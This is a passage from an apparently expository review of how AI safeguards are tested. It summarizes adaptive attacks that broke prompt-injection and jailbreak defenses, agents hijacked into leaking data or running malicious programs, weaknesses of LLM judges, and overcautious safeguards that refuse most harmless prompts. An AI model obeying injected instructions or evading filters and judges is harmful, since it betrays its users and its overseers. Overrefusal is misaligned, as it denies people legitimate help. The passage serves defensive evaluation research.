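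One of the ten defenses was a classifier of handwritten digits that its designers had retrained with an eleventh category, for altered images. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, it caught 98.5% of the images they had altered to fool the original classifier. They then ran the same attack on the retrained classifier itself, and it succeeded every time, with alterations only about 10% larger on average. The 98.5% measured how well the detector recognized attacks on a different system.

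Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious way to score attack attempts often made a detector look much more robust than it was.

### Obfuscated gradients

Some later defenses seemed to withstand gradient-based attacks, even when the attacker had full access to the classifier. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine of them, all accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and found that seven owed their apparent robustness to obfuscated gradients. These defenses disrupt the gradient signal that guides the attacker's search, but the classifier still makes the same mistakes, and a better search can find them.

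Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a classifier changes its answer when that brightness rises above 0.62. The defender adds a step that rounds brightness to the nearest 0.1 before the image reaches the classifier. Raising the pixel to 0.51 now has no effect, because it still rounds to 0.5. The gradient is therefore zero, and a program that follows it will stop immediately. A tester could easily conclude that the classifier is robust. But a brightness of 0.66 rounds to 0.7, which still changes the answer. An attacker who knows about the rounding can compute the gradient as if the rounding weren't there and follow it to a brightness that works.

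Athalye and colleagues call this a shattered gradient. Other defenses altered each image at random before classifying it, so the gradient pointed in a different direction each time. The researchers recovered a usable direction by averaging over many random alterations. A third type of defense put the image through so many rounds of computation that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or grew out of control, so the researchers reformulated the search to avoid those computations.

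With these techniques, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defenses completely and one partially. The six classified between 0% and 9% of the attacked images correctly when tested without the other protection that some designers had combined with them. The seventh, which they tested on handwritten digits, still got 55% right.

The researchers also list warning signs of obfuscated gradients. One is that an attack that can't see inside the classifier succeeds more often than one that can, probably because the better-informed attack got stuck.

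### What survived

The other two defenses used adversarial training, which means training a classifier on adversarial examples until it labels them correctly. The more successful version, by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, puts the attacker inside the training process. At each step, a program searches for the worst small change to each training image, and the training then adjusts the classifier's parameters, θ, to reduce the resulting errors. The aim is to find the θ that minimizes:

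average over images (x, y) of [ maximum over allowed changes δ of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here y is the correct label for image x, and the loss measures how wrong the classifier is. The formula has the same structure as the worst-case share for harmful requests. The search runs repeatedly during training, so the attacks adapt as the classifier improves.

Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims for this defense. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color images, the trained classifier labeled 47% of attacked images correctly when no color value could change by more than about 3% of its full range. That is better than 0% but still poor, since an ordinary classifier gets about 95% of the unaltered images right. The method was also hard to use on larger image collections, and training against one kind of change gave only limited protection against others. The other adversarially trained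 defense, which relied partly on adversarial examples made in advance for a different model, got only 15% right, even though the allowed changes were half as large.

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, showed that basic techniques about ten years old can still fool six current commercial models that read images, with success rates from 22% to 100%.

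### Adaptive tests that were too weak

Researchers responded to these failures by testing their own defenses against adaptive attacks. Almost no published defense came with such a test in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then broke all thirteen defenses they examined from leading conferences, although the designers of almost all of them had already tested them against adaptive attacks. Most of the defenses added no robustness at all. The designers of twelve acknowledged that the new attacks worked, and the thirteenth team didn't reply.

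The original tests had failed for fairly ordinary reasons. Designers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. Others scored attempts by a poor measure of success, so even a perfect search would have found the wrong inputs. One defense deliberately scrambled its gradients, although Athalye and colleagues had explained two years earlier why that doesn't work. The attacks that succeeded were consistently simpler than those that had failed. Complicated defenses often depended on only one or two of their parts, so attacking those parts was enough.

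Training against a weak attack can even make a defense worse. Many designers combined their method with adversarial training and claimed the combination was stronger than either alone. Tramèr and colleagues found that many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. Training can't correct a classifier's real mistakes if the attack it uses doesn't find them.

Adaptive attacks can be partly automated, although Tramèr and colleagues concluded that they could not be, because each defense needs its own. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, broke earlier attacks into reusable parts and wrote a program that searches for good combinations. They tested it on 24 defenses and compared it with the best existing automated tool. It found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples for ten of the models,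 and did about as well or slightly better for the rest. But the program could only recombine existing ideas, and Yao and colleagues thought that finding truly new attacks still could not be automated.

### Twelve defenses for language models

When researchers turned to language models, many of them went back to static test sets. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue that adaptive testing had become worse than it was for image classifiers a decade earlier. To show what this was hiding, they attacked twelve published defenses of four kinds:

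- Prompting defenses add text to the model's input. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a passage that a program has optimized to prevent jailbreaks.
- Training defenses (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) train the model on examples of attacks.
- Filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor) use a separate classifier to detect attacks.
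- Secret-knowledge defenses rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the untrusted text, and treats the text as an attack if the model fails. MELON runs an agent a second time with a different request from the user. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction probably came from the data.

The researchers chose whichever attack seemed most promising for each defense. One method used gradients, which are less reliable for text than for images because words can't change by tiny amounts. Another used reinforcement learning, which trains an attacking model by rewarding it for attempts that score well. A third used an evolutionary search, in which one language model rewrites the best of its earlier attempts and a second rates each attempt from 1 to 10. The search could query the target up to 800 times,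 though its success rate usually stopped rising after 100 to 200 queries.

The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. It also got past Data Sentinel every time and made the model do the attacker's task about as accurately as an undefended model would. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, a public test set in which an agent works with simulated email, chat and travel bookings. The evolutionary search raised that to 96%. AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, but the evolutionary search succeeded over 95% of the time.

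These headline comparisons don't show how much the results depend on the model behind the defense. Nasr and colleagues also tested each AgentDojo defense on several models, using 80 scenarios. The table shows attack success rates for two of these models. The last column gives the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that the agent completed with each defense in place.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, static attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
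|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

(The rates for Protect AI leave out some attack tasks that its filter made impossible for an unrelated reason.)

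The GPT-5 Mini columns show how a vendor's test results can mislead. The static attack never worked on this model, even without a defense. A company could add any filter to the model, even one that did nothing, and truthfully report that the combined system blocked every attack in a well-known public test. The 1% figure for Spotlighting has a similar problem because it comes from a test on MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist prompt injection.

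PIGuard held up best among the filters, but Gemini completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard in place, down from 74% without it. Many of the successful attacks read like routine office notes, so a filter that blocked them would also block a lot of harmless text.

Nasr and colleagues write that the prompting defenses offered no improvement over an undefended model. In their own tests on GPT-5 Mini, however, Spotlighting cut the search's success rate from 75% to 47%, so the claim seems slightly overstated. That gap is too large to be sampling error on 80 scenarios. But they ran each search only once, and they say that results vary a lot between runs. They expect a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too.

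On Llama 3.3 70B, the attack search beat the MELON defense 76% of the time without being told how MELON works. When the researchers gave the attacking model full knowledge of the MELON paper and its implementation, the rate rose to 95%. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a defense should be judged as if attackers know how it works, so 95% is the figure to quote. That assumption is realistic here because MELON's designers published their method.

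### People against programs

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants attacked agents in 40 challenges, some with defenses and some without. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it responded to each attempt, but they didn't know which defense was in place, if any. They beat every challenge and found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON.

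Most individual attempts failed. In one challenge, which paired MELON with a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, only 0.4% of submissions succeeded. A tester who checked 100 of them at random would probably have found no successes and might have called the defense robust.

The contest and the automated search shared 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and the participants together succeeded in all of them. This comparison favors the participants, because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario while the search ran only once. Among the three participants who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. The result is better evidence for using many different attackers than for believing that people are better attackers than programs.

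### How far the results extend

The study measured whether someone could break each defense, not how difficult it was. The researchers deliberately gave the attacker plenty of computing power, and in the tests of filters the attacker could see the filter's confidence score. Few real attackers have such advantages. Lacking them makes an attack harder but doesn't change whether one exists. Readers also can't use the success rates to rank the twelve defenses, because the test sets and attack methods varied between defenses.

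More importantly, Nasr and colleagues left out designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted data. Instructions hidden in that data arrive too late to change the plan, so the attacks would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Leaving these designs out was reasonable, because they work only for some tasks and make the agent less useful. But because of the omission, the twelve failures don't show that every known defense fails.

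*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that in 2025 Zhan and colleagues tested eight prompt injection defenses and bypassed all of them, with success rates above 50%.

### The CAISI tests

The US government had found a similar gap. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes tests of an agent built on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to prompt injection. AgentDojo's strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, and the best succeeded 81% of the time.

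The team developed its attacks on one random set of tasks and measured them on others, so the 81% doesn't come from tuning the attacks to the test tasks. The new attacks also worked in three simulated environments that the team hadn't used to develop them. An attacker may therefore not need to know much about a particular victim's setup.

CAISI also found that an average can hide the most serious failures. Across five harmful tasks, attacks succeeded on average 57% of the time with a single attempt and 80% of the time within 25 attempts. The tasks ranged from emailing a stranger a harmless message to running a malicious program that could give an attacker control of the user's computer. The agent often ran the malicious program, which should worry a company much more than an unwanted email.

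### Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measures how much attackers gain by adapting to a defense. In the main comparison, a user asks Gemini 2.0 to summarize a calendar event, and text hidden in the event is meant to make the model leak the user's passport number. The researchers tested each defense against three automated attacks, developed first against Gemini with no defense and then against Gemini with that defense in place. The table gives the success rate of the best of the three attacks.

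| Defense | Attacks developed without the defense | Attacks developed against the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of attacks added to the prompt | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing the untrusted text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning placed at the end of the prompt | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Filter for statistically odd text | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Asking the model to check itself | 44.2% | 66.2% |
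| Classifier that sees the untrusted text | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| Classifier that sees only the user's request and the reply | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Adaptation helped the attacker against six of the eight defenses. Against the other two, adaptive attacks succeeded less often than attacks developed on the undefended model. Shi and colleagues suspect something like obfuscated gradients, where the defense gives the attacker's search a poor signal and the search gets stuck. A tester who ran only adaptive attacks against the classifier that sees the untrusted text would have reported a 15% attack success rate, when an existing attack succeeded 68% of the time. An attacker who knows about the defense can still use the older attack, so testers should run both kinds and report the higher figure.

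The last row shows one of the best results for any defense in these studies. This classifier never receives the attacker's text. It checks only whether the reply makes sense given the user's request, so the attacker can influence it only indirectly, through that reply. A tool that sends out a passport number when the user wanted a summary is easy to spot. But the test was narrow, with three automated attacks in one scenario, and agents often have to take actions that the user didn't spell out.

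Google DeepMind then used adversarial training on Gemini 2.5. The researchers first tested the model on 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. These attacks succeeded 92% of the time on the old model and 18% on the new one. The researchers then developed new attacks against Gemini 2.5, and the best one succeeded 94.6% of the time in the calendar scenario. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that without this second test, they would have overestimated the model's robustness.

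The training did help in places. In an email scenario, it reduced the same attack method's success rate from 99.8% to 53.6%. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so this may be another case of adversarial training protecting mainly against the attacks it covered.

### Stronger attackers in 2026

By late 2026, the newest models had become much harder to hijack. Kurakin and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, report that attacks from a large public contest succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Contestants wrote these attacks earlier for other models, so the low rates don't show that the same people would fail if they tried again on the newer ones.

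To find out whether the problem was really solved, the researchers built an attacker from 16 AI agents in eight teams. The agents share notes and can see one another's best attempts, and together they get 320 tries at each of 100 scenarios. The target has to resist every try for a scenario to count as resisted. When the attacking agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, Google's strongest model in the study, the results were:

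| Target model | Scenarios resisted for 150 tries | Scenarios resisted for all 320 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

On Gray Swan's static benchmark, Gemini 3.7 Flash had an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts. Here, adaptive attackers broke 94% of scenarios. The tests also differ in other ways, including the number of attempts, but nobody could have predicted the second result from the first.

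The measured strength of a safeguard also depends on the attacker's capability. When six weaker models took turns running the attack, Gemini 4 Argon resisted between 97% and 100% of scenarios for 150 tries. A developer who tested it only with those models would have thought it almost unbreakable. Reading the target's reasoning also helped the attacker. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, Argon resisted every scenario for 150 tries when its reasoning was hidden, but only 92% of them when its reasoning was visible.

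Attackers gained even more by learning from one scenario to the next. When Argon started with no stored strategies, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood all 150 tries in 35% of scenarios. That share fell to 5% when the researchers let the attacking agents save each successful strategy and reuse it later. Most tests start afresh for each item, so they don't measure this gain.

These results probably overstate the danger to an ordinary Gemini user. The researchers switched off the defenses that Google places around the model. They also asked for harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, such as logging a heart rate during a conversation about tutoring, so a model couldn't protect itself by recognizing that an action was dangerous. In a smaller test, they left these defenses on for Gemini 3.6 Flash and used a weaker attacking model, which succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries. An existing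 public attack tool succeeded in 2 of the 80.

### Which defenses have held up

Some designers of new defenses now report adaptive tests, but these can be small or inconclusive. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) used 420 cases for its static tests and only 40 for its adaptive ones. Even if none of 40 randomly chosen attacks had succeeded, the true failure rate could still have been 7%.

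*RAISED* (2026), which presents another defense, claims robustness only to static attacks. It also tried an adaptive attack, but for most combinations of model and defense the attack's score never rose above zero, so the search had no signal to guide it. The paper omits these runs from its results and states that a failed search "is not evidence of adaptive robustness". Many designers of image defenses made the mistake of treating such failures as evidence of robustness.

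The defenses that have done best so far leave the decision to something the attacker can't talk to. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacking program that tried to extract secrets from a model over hundreds of rounds, revising its strategy as it went. The program faced nine configurations of defenses, and every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held used ordinary program code to check the model's replies before they reached the user, and it let through no secrets in 15,000 attacks.

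That result is impressive, but the task is narrow. A developer who knows exactly which secrets to protect can write code that looks for them. The same approach can't replace a classifier that screens answers about chemistry, because nobody can list every sentence that would help a poisoner.

CaMeL and similar designs apply the same idea to an agent's actions, using fixed rules outside the model to limit what hidden instructions can do. They may be much stronger than the defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke, but even a well-argued design needs to be tested by a serious attempt to defeat it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes such a test, with an attacker who knows the rules and looks for ways around them. The defenses might hold, or they might fail as the earlier ones did. As of June 2026, according to the paper, "neither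 is known today".

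## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

When an attacker is trying to get a secret password, a few lines of code can check whether the password appears in the reply. Most tests of safeguards have no such check. A judge, which can be a person or a program, has to read a long answer about chemistry or hacking and decide whether it would help an attacker. A large test can produce millions of replies, so the judge is usually another language model.

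Judges apply different standards for what counts as a successful attack. The loosest counts any reply that isn't a refusal. A stricter one requires specific instructions that address the request, and the strictest also requires those instructions to be correct. The same replies can give very different attack success rates under these standards, so a tester has to state which one the judge used.

### How a judge's errors change the result

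A judge can miss a real breach or flag a harmless reply. Let α be the true attack success rate, TPR (the true positive rate) the share of real breaches the judge catches, and FPR (the false positive rate) the share of harmless replies it flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give the rate that a tester will observe on average:

observed ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports these error rates for the judge that FAR.AI uses. It caught 76.4% of real breaches and wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless replies. If attacks succeed half the time, a tester using this judge will observe an ASR of about 39%. If they succeed 1% of the time, the observed ASR will be about 3%, because false alarms outnumber real breaches. The judge therefore makes a safeguard look stronger than it is when the true rate is above about 9%, and weaker when the true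 rate is below that.

A tester who knows both error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

α = (observed ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. But the error rates are also estimates, based on a sample of replies that people have labeled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive a confidence interval that includes this extra uncertainty in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Suppose FAR.AI's judge flags 97 of 1,000 attacks, which corrects to a true rate of 10%. The 95% interval runs from about 7% to 13%. Running more attacks could narrow it only to about 8% to 12%, because the rest of the uncertainty comes from the labeled sample.

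A test that finds no breaches also needs correcting for breaches the judge misses. If the judge flags none of 100 random attacks, the zero-failure bound is 3.0% (2.95% before rounding), but this limits only the rate of breaches the judge would flag. If the judge catches 75% of breaches, dividing by 0.75 raises the bound for all breaches to 3.9%. The tester would need 134 attacks with no flags, rather than 100, to bring it back to 3.0%.

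This assumes that the judge misses breaches at random. If it always misses a certain kind of answer, such as one in an unusual format, no number of clean trials can rule out attacks that produce such answers.

### FAR.AI's check of its own judge

FAR.AI's judge combines three automated graders, all running on GPT-5.4-mini. They score how fully a reply complies, whether it addresses the attacker's goal, and how much of the expected harmful content it contains. A reply counts as a breach only if it passes all three. To check this judge, five members of FAR.AI's red team labeled 600 replies by hand. Reviewers then rechecked the 84 replies on which the judge disagreed with the first human label, without seeing either verdict. The table gives the final error rates.

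| Target model | Harmless replies flagged | Real breaches missed | 95% interval for the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 100 (0%) | no breaches in sample | unknown |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 100 (2.0%) | no breaches in sample | unknown |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 87 (4.6%) | 21 of 85 (24.7%) | 16.8% to 34.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 2 of 67 (3.0%) | 37 of 161 (23.0%) | 17.2% to 30.1% |
| All four | 8 of 354 (2.3%) | 58 of 246 (23.6%) | 18.7% to 29.3% |

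The first two rows have gaps because the sample contained no breaches of Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, so nobody knows how often this judge would miss one. A miss would matter most for models like these, because a single breach could overturn a clean result.

Human labels can be wrong too. The red team first labeled five GPT-5.5 replies as breaches that the judge had not flagged, and the reviewers later agreed with the judge on all five. The reviewers checked only disagreements, so their changes could only bring the labels closer to the judge's verdicts, and the final error rates may be somewhat too low.

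The misses also make it harder for an attack to qualify as a universal jailbreak, which in FAR.AI's tests must succeed on at least 75% of the requests in a domain. The judge missed a third of real breaches in biology. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% on average and fail to qualify. Some biology jailbreaks did qualify against Grok 4.3, so the judge must do better on some attacks than on others. Timm and colleagues argue that the misses don't affect their ranking of the models. That seems right for Gemini and Grok, which have similar miss rates, but the number of jailbreaks found is probably too low.

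### Judges that refuse to judge

Many judges are general-purpose models trained to refuse harmful requests, so they sometimes refuse to grade a harmful reply. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), the judge refused to grade only 240 of 8,003 replies (3%), but a second model graded all 240 and judged that the attack had succeeded in most of them (167).

A program that counts a reply as safe unless the judge's verdict is "harmful" would have understated the attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most of the safeguards in the study. For the model with no safeguards, it would have reported 66% instead of 74%. This error makes safeguards look stronger than they are, and a reader can't detect it from the final score. Testers should report how often the judge refused, and what the attack success rate would be if all the replies it refused to judge were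 breaches or if none were.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also had one person label 618 replies, chosen mainly because the judge had refused to grade them or had given inconsistent verdicts. The person found 494 breaches, while the automated graders found 402. The graders' miss rate on ordinary replies is probably lower, since these were the hard cases. When the main judge graded the same reply twice, its verdict changed 4.7% of the time.

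### When judges distort comparisons

The judge's error rates can also differ between the systems being compared. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that attackers breach half the time. The judge is right about 80% of replies from each. For the first system, it catches 76% of breaches and wrongly flags 16% of harmless replies; for the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. The measured breach rates are therefore 46% and 60%, so the first system looks safer although the two are equally vulnerable.

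Changing the judge can reverse which model appears safer. In one study, a jailbreak's measured success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a judge based on fixed rules, but 64% and 36% with a judge based on ChatGPT. Beyer and colleagues ran two common judges on more than five million replies and found that the results differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% for particular models.

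Each attempt gives a judge another chance to flag a harmless reply by mistake, so false alarms inflate the success rates of attacks that try many times. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes an audit in which people labeled 6,642 replies that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. Four other judges did little better than chance at separating the real breaches from the false alarms. In one comparison, an attack that can try thousands of variations of each request had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest once the researchers discounted false alarms. A single flagged reply from such an attack is therefore weak evidence of a breach. Using several judges doesn't solve the problem, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict.

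The researchers labeled only replies that the first judge had flagged, so the results don't show how well judges do on replies in general. Nobody checked for breaches that the first judge had missed, so the correction could only lower the success rates. In FAR.AI's check, however, missed breaches far outnumbered false alarms, so a tester can't assume that a judge will err on the side of flagging too many replies.

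The obvious remedy is to measure the judge's error rates separately for each model and attack. Reusing rates measured on one model for another saves work, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can be worse than making no correction. The correction formula divides by TPR − FPR, so if a judge is barely better than chance, a small error in the reused rates becomes a large error in the result. When Fiedler compared two models' answers to exam questions, correcting with reused rates gave a high-confidence result that the less accurate model was the more accurate one.

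Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 replies by hand for each new attack or defense. If a safeguard is very strong, those 100 may contain no breaches, so the tester can't measure how often the judge misses a breach. The tester could get examples from a copy of the model with its safeguards removed, although those may be easier for the judge to recognize.

### Requests that aren't harmful

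Even with a perfect judge, a test can't show that an attack succeeded if the model would have complied with the request anyway. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods using 160 requests they wrote, which were meant to violate AI companies' usage policies. By the study's own standard, models complied with 31% to 52% of these requests without any jailbreak, and with at least 80% in some categories.

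Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests about political activity with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. The policy clearly prohibited complying with one request. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Many were only questions about whether the model could do something. When given one request for help producing social media posts for a campaign, Llama 3 only requested more information.

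Suppose a fifth of the requests in a test are harmless. A model that answers those and refuses the rest has behaved correctly, but a judge that counts every answer as a breach will give it an attack success rate of 20%. The developer could then lower the rate to zero, without making the model any safer, by making it refuse the harmless requests too.

Extreme requests can also make a safeguard look better than it is, because they may be easier to recognize. Timm and colleagues avoided worst-case scenarios partly for this reason. They had two outside experts rate each of their 180 technical requests on whether it made scientific sense and how harmful it could be. The experts agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where a dangerous procedure may also have a legitimate industrial use. This is a good reason to report results for each domain separately.

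### Jailbreaks that yield nothing useful

A screenshot of a successful jailbreak is also a single example, this time chosen by the attacker. The model's reply may look dangerous but be wrong or too vague to use. In 2024 Alexandra Souly and colleagues introduced StrongREJECT, a method that scores how specific and convincing a jailbroken reply is instead of only checking for a refusal. Souly's team found that many published jailbreaks got the model to comply but produced worse answers than an ordinary request would, as Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*.

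Researchers call this loss of quality the jailbreak tax. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured it with mathematics and biology questions that have known answers. Some jailbreaks cut the model's accuracy by up to 91%, while others barely reduced it. How often a jailbreak got past the refusals was not clearly linked to how good the answers were. A ranking of jailbreaks by ASR could therefore put a nearly useless one at the top.

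The 2025 study also found that jailbreaks reduced accuracy just as much in more capable models, but newer results contradict this. Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, again using harmless biology questions. The smallest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its usual accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost only 7.7%. Opus 4.6 lost just 2% under the strongest jailbreak, which got past Anthropic's classifiers on 92% to 100% of a small set of harmful requests.

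The questions were multiple-choice, and picking the right answer is easier than writing instructions that someone could follow. In a preliminary experiment with a longer task that the model had to carry out itself, a subset of the jailbreaks cut performance by 40% on average. Still, the researchers recommend that developers stop relying on the jailbreak tax when they argue that a model is safe. That is sensible advice, since the tax has shrunk as models have improved.

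An attack that gets a real and useful answer once may not do so again. Beyer and colleagues point out that researchers often test attacks with the model set to choose the most probable token every time, and that an attack that works this way may not work reliably under normal settings. Even with that setting, the reply can change. Alotaibi and Ahmed reran 700 prompts this way and got a different reply 6.3% of the time. Someone who finds a jailbreak can send it 20 more times and report how many attempts worked.

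### What one real break proves

Suppose an expert confirms that the request was harmful, the answer was correct and detailed, and it came from the system the public uses. That one case proves the model can supply the information and that at least one input gets it past all the safeguards. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this kind of red-teaming as an "existence proof", which can reveal a weakness nobody thought to look for. The developer can fix that weakness without knowing the overall failure rate.

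A jailbreak that produces a wrong answer proves less than one that produces a correct answer, but developers shouldn't ignore it. The safeguards still failed to stop the model from answering, and the answer was harmless only because the model didn't know enough to get it right. A more capable model with the same safeguards might answer correctly.

### Counting false refusals

A blocking rate means little without a false-refusal rate. A filter that blocks every message would block the attack in every demonstration, and its attack success rate (ASR) would be zero however many attacks a tester tried and however good the judge was.

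A false-refusal rate that sounds low can still affect many people, because most users aren't attackers. Suppose one message in 10,000 is an attack, and a filter blocks every attack but also 1% of harmless messages. Out of a million messages, it will block 100 attacks and about 10,000 harmless messages. A presenter could show any of those 100 blocked attacks without the audience learning that the filter also blocked harmless messages.

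Beyer and colleagues argue that researchers should always report safety and false refusals together, and found that few did so thoroughly. Many checked only that the defended model still did well on general ability tests, without trying harmless requests that sound dangerous. The extra computation is a poor reason to skip these requests, because each needs only one reply, while an attack may need thousands of attempts.

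The choice of harmless requests matters as much as the choice of attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed set each of their adjustable filters to block 1% of ordinary instructions in a sample. But when they combined all seven safeguards, the system refused 83% of the harmless prompts in their test. Ordinary users would probably see far fewer refusals, since the study drew its harmless prompts from sets meant to expose overcautious models. Still, a developer who reported only the 1% setting would seriously mislead readers about how the system treats users such as toxicology students.

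False refusals also complicate comparisons between filters. If one filter blocks 95% of attacks and 10% of harmless requests, and another blocks 90% of attacks and 0.1% of harmless requests, the first may block more attacks only because its threshold is lower. A fairer test would adjust the thresholds until both filters refuse the same share of the same harmless requests, then compare how many attacks each blocks.

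## Safeguards in layers

Developers rarely rely on a single safeguard. If a filter misses one attack in ten, they can put another filter behind it, so an attack has to get past both. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) explains the reasoning: "if one safeguard fails the others may still succeed". Engineers call this defense in depth, and often picture it as slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes in every slice line up. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) note in *STACK* that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all cite defense in depth in their safety plans.

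*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten hypothetical safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together only once in ten billion cases. But if they always fail in the same cases, the ten together still fail 10% of the time. Demonstrating each technique separately can't show which of these is closer to the truth, because it doesn't show how much the failures overlap.

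### How often two layers fail together

Suppose two layers check the same input, and an attack succeeds only if both miss it. Let p₁ and p₂ be their failure rates, and let ρ be the correlation between their failures. For yes-or-no outcomes, ρ is the amount by which the joint failure rate exceeds p₁p₂, divided by the product of the two standard deviations. The standard deviation for a layer with failure rate p is √(p(1 − p)), so:

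joint failure rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two layers each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, they fail together 1% of the time. If their failures have a correlation of 0.6, they fail together 1% + 0.6 × (10% × 90%), or 6.4%, of the time.

| Correlation between the layers | Both layers fail | Share of one layer's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| −0.11 | 0% | 100% |
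| 0 (independent) | 1% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 63% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 36% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

A second layer can therefore help even if its failures are strongly correlated with the first layer's. At a correlation of 0.6, it still stops about a third of the attacks that the first layer misses. But a developer who assumed the failures were independent would expect 1% of attacks to get through, when more than 6% actually would.

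Layers can fail together even if their designs have nothing in common. Suppose 20% of attacks are hard to recognize. Each of two layers misses half of these, independently of the other, and catches all the easy ones. Each layer then fails on 10% of attacks, but both fail on 5%, a correlation of 0.44. Software engineers have known about this effect since the 1980s, when they hoped that independently written versions of a program would rarely fail on the same input.

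### Choosing a second layer

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the overlap between safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before it carries them out. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 dangerous actions in the test. If the judges had failed independently, about 1.1% of the actions would have got past both, but 5.2% did, a correlation of about 0.43.

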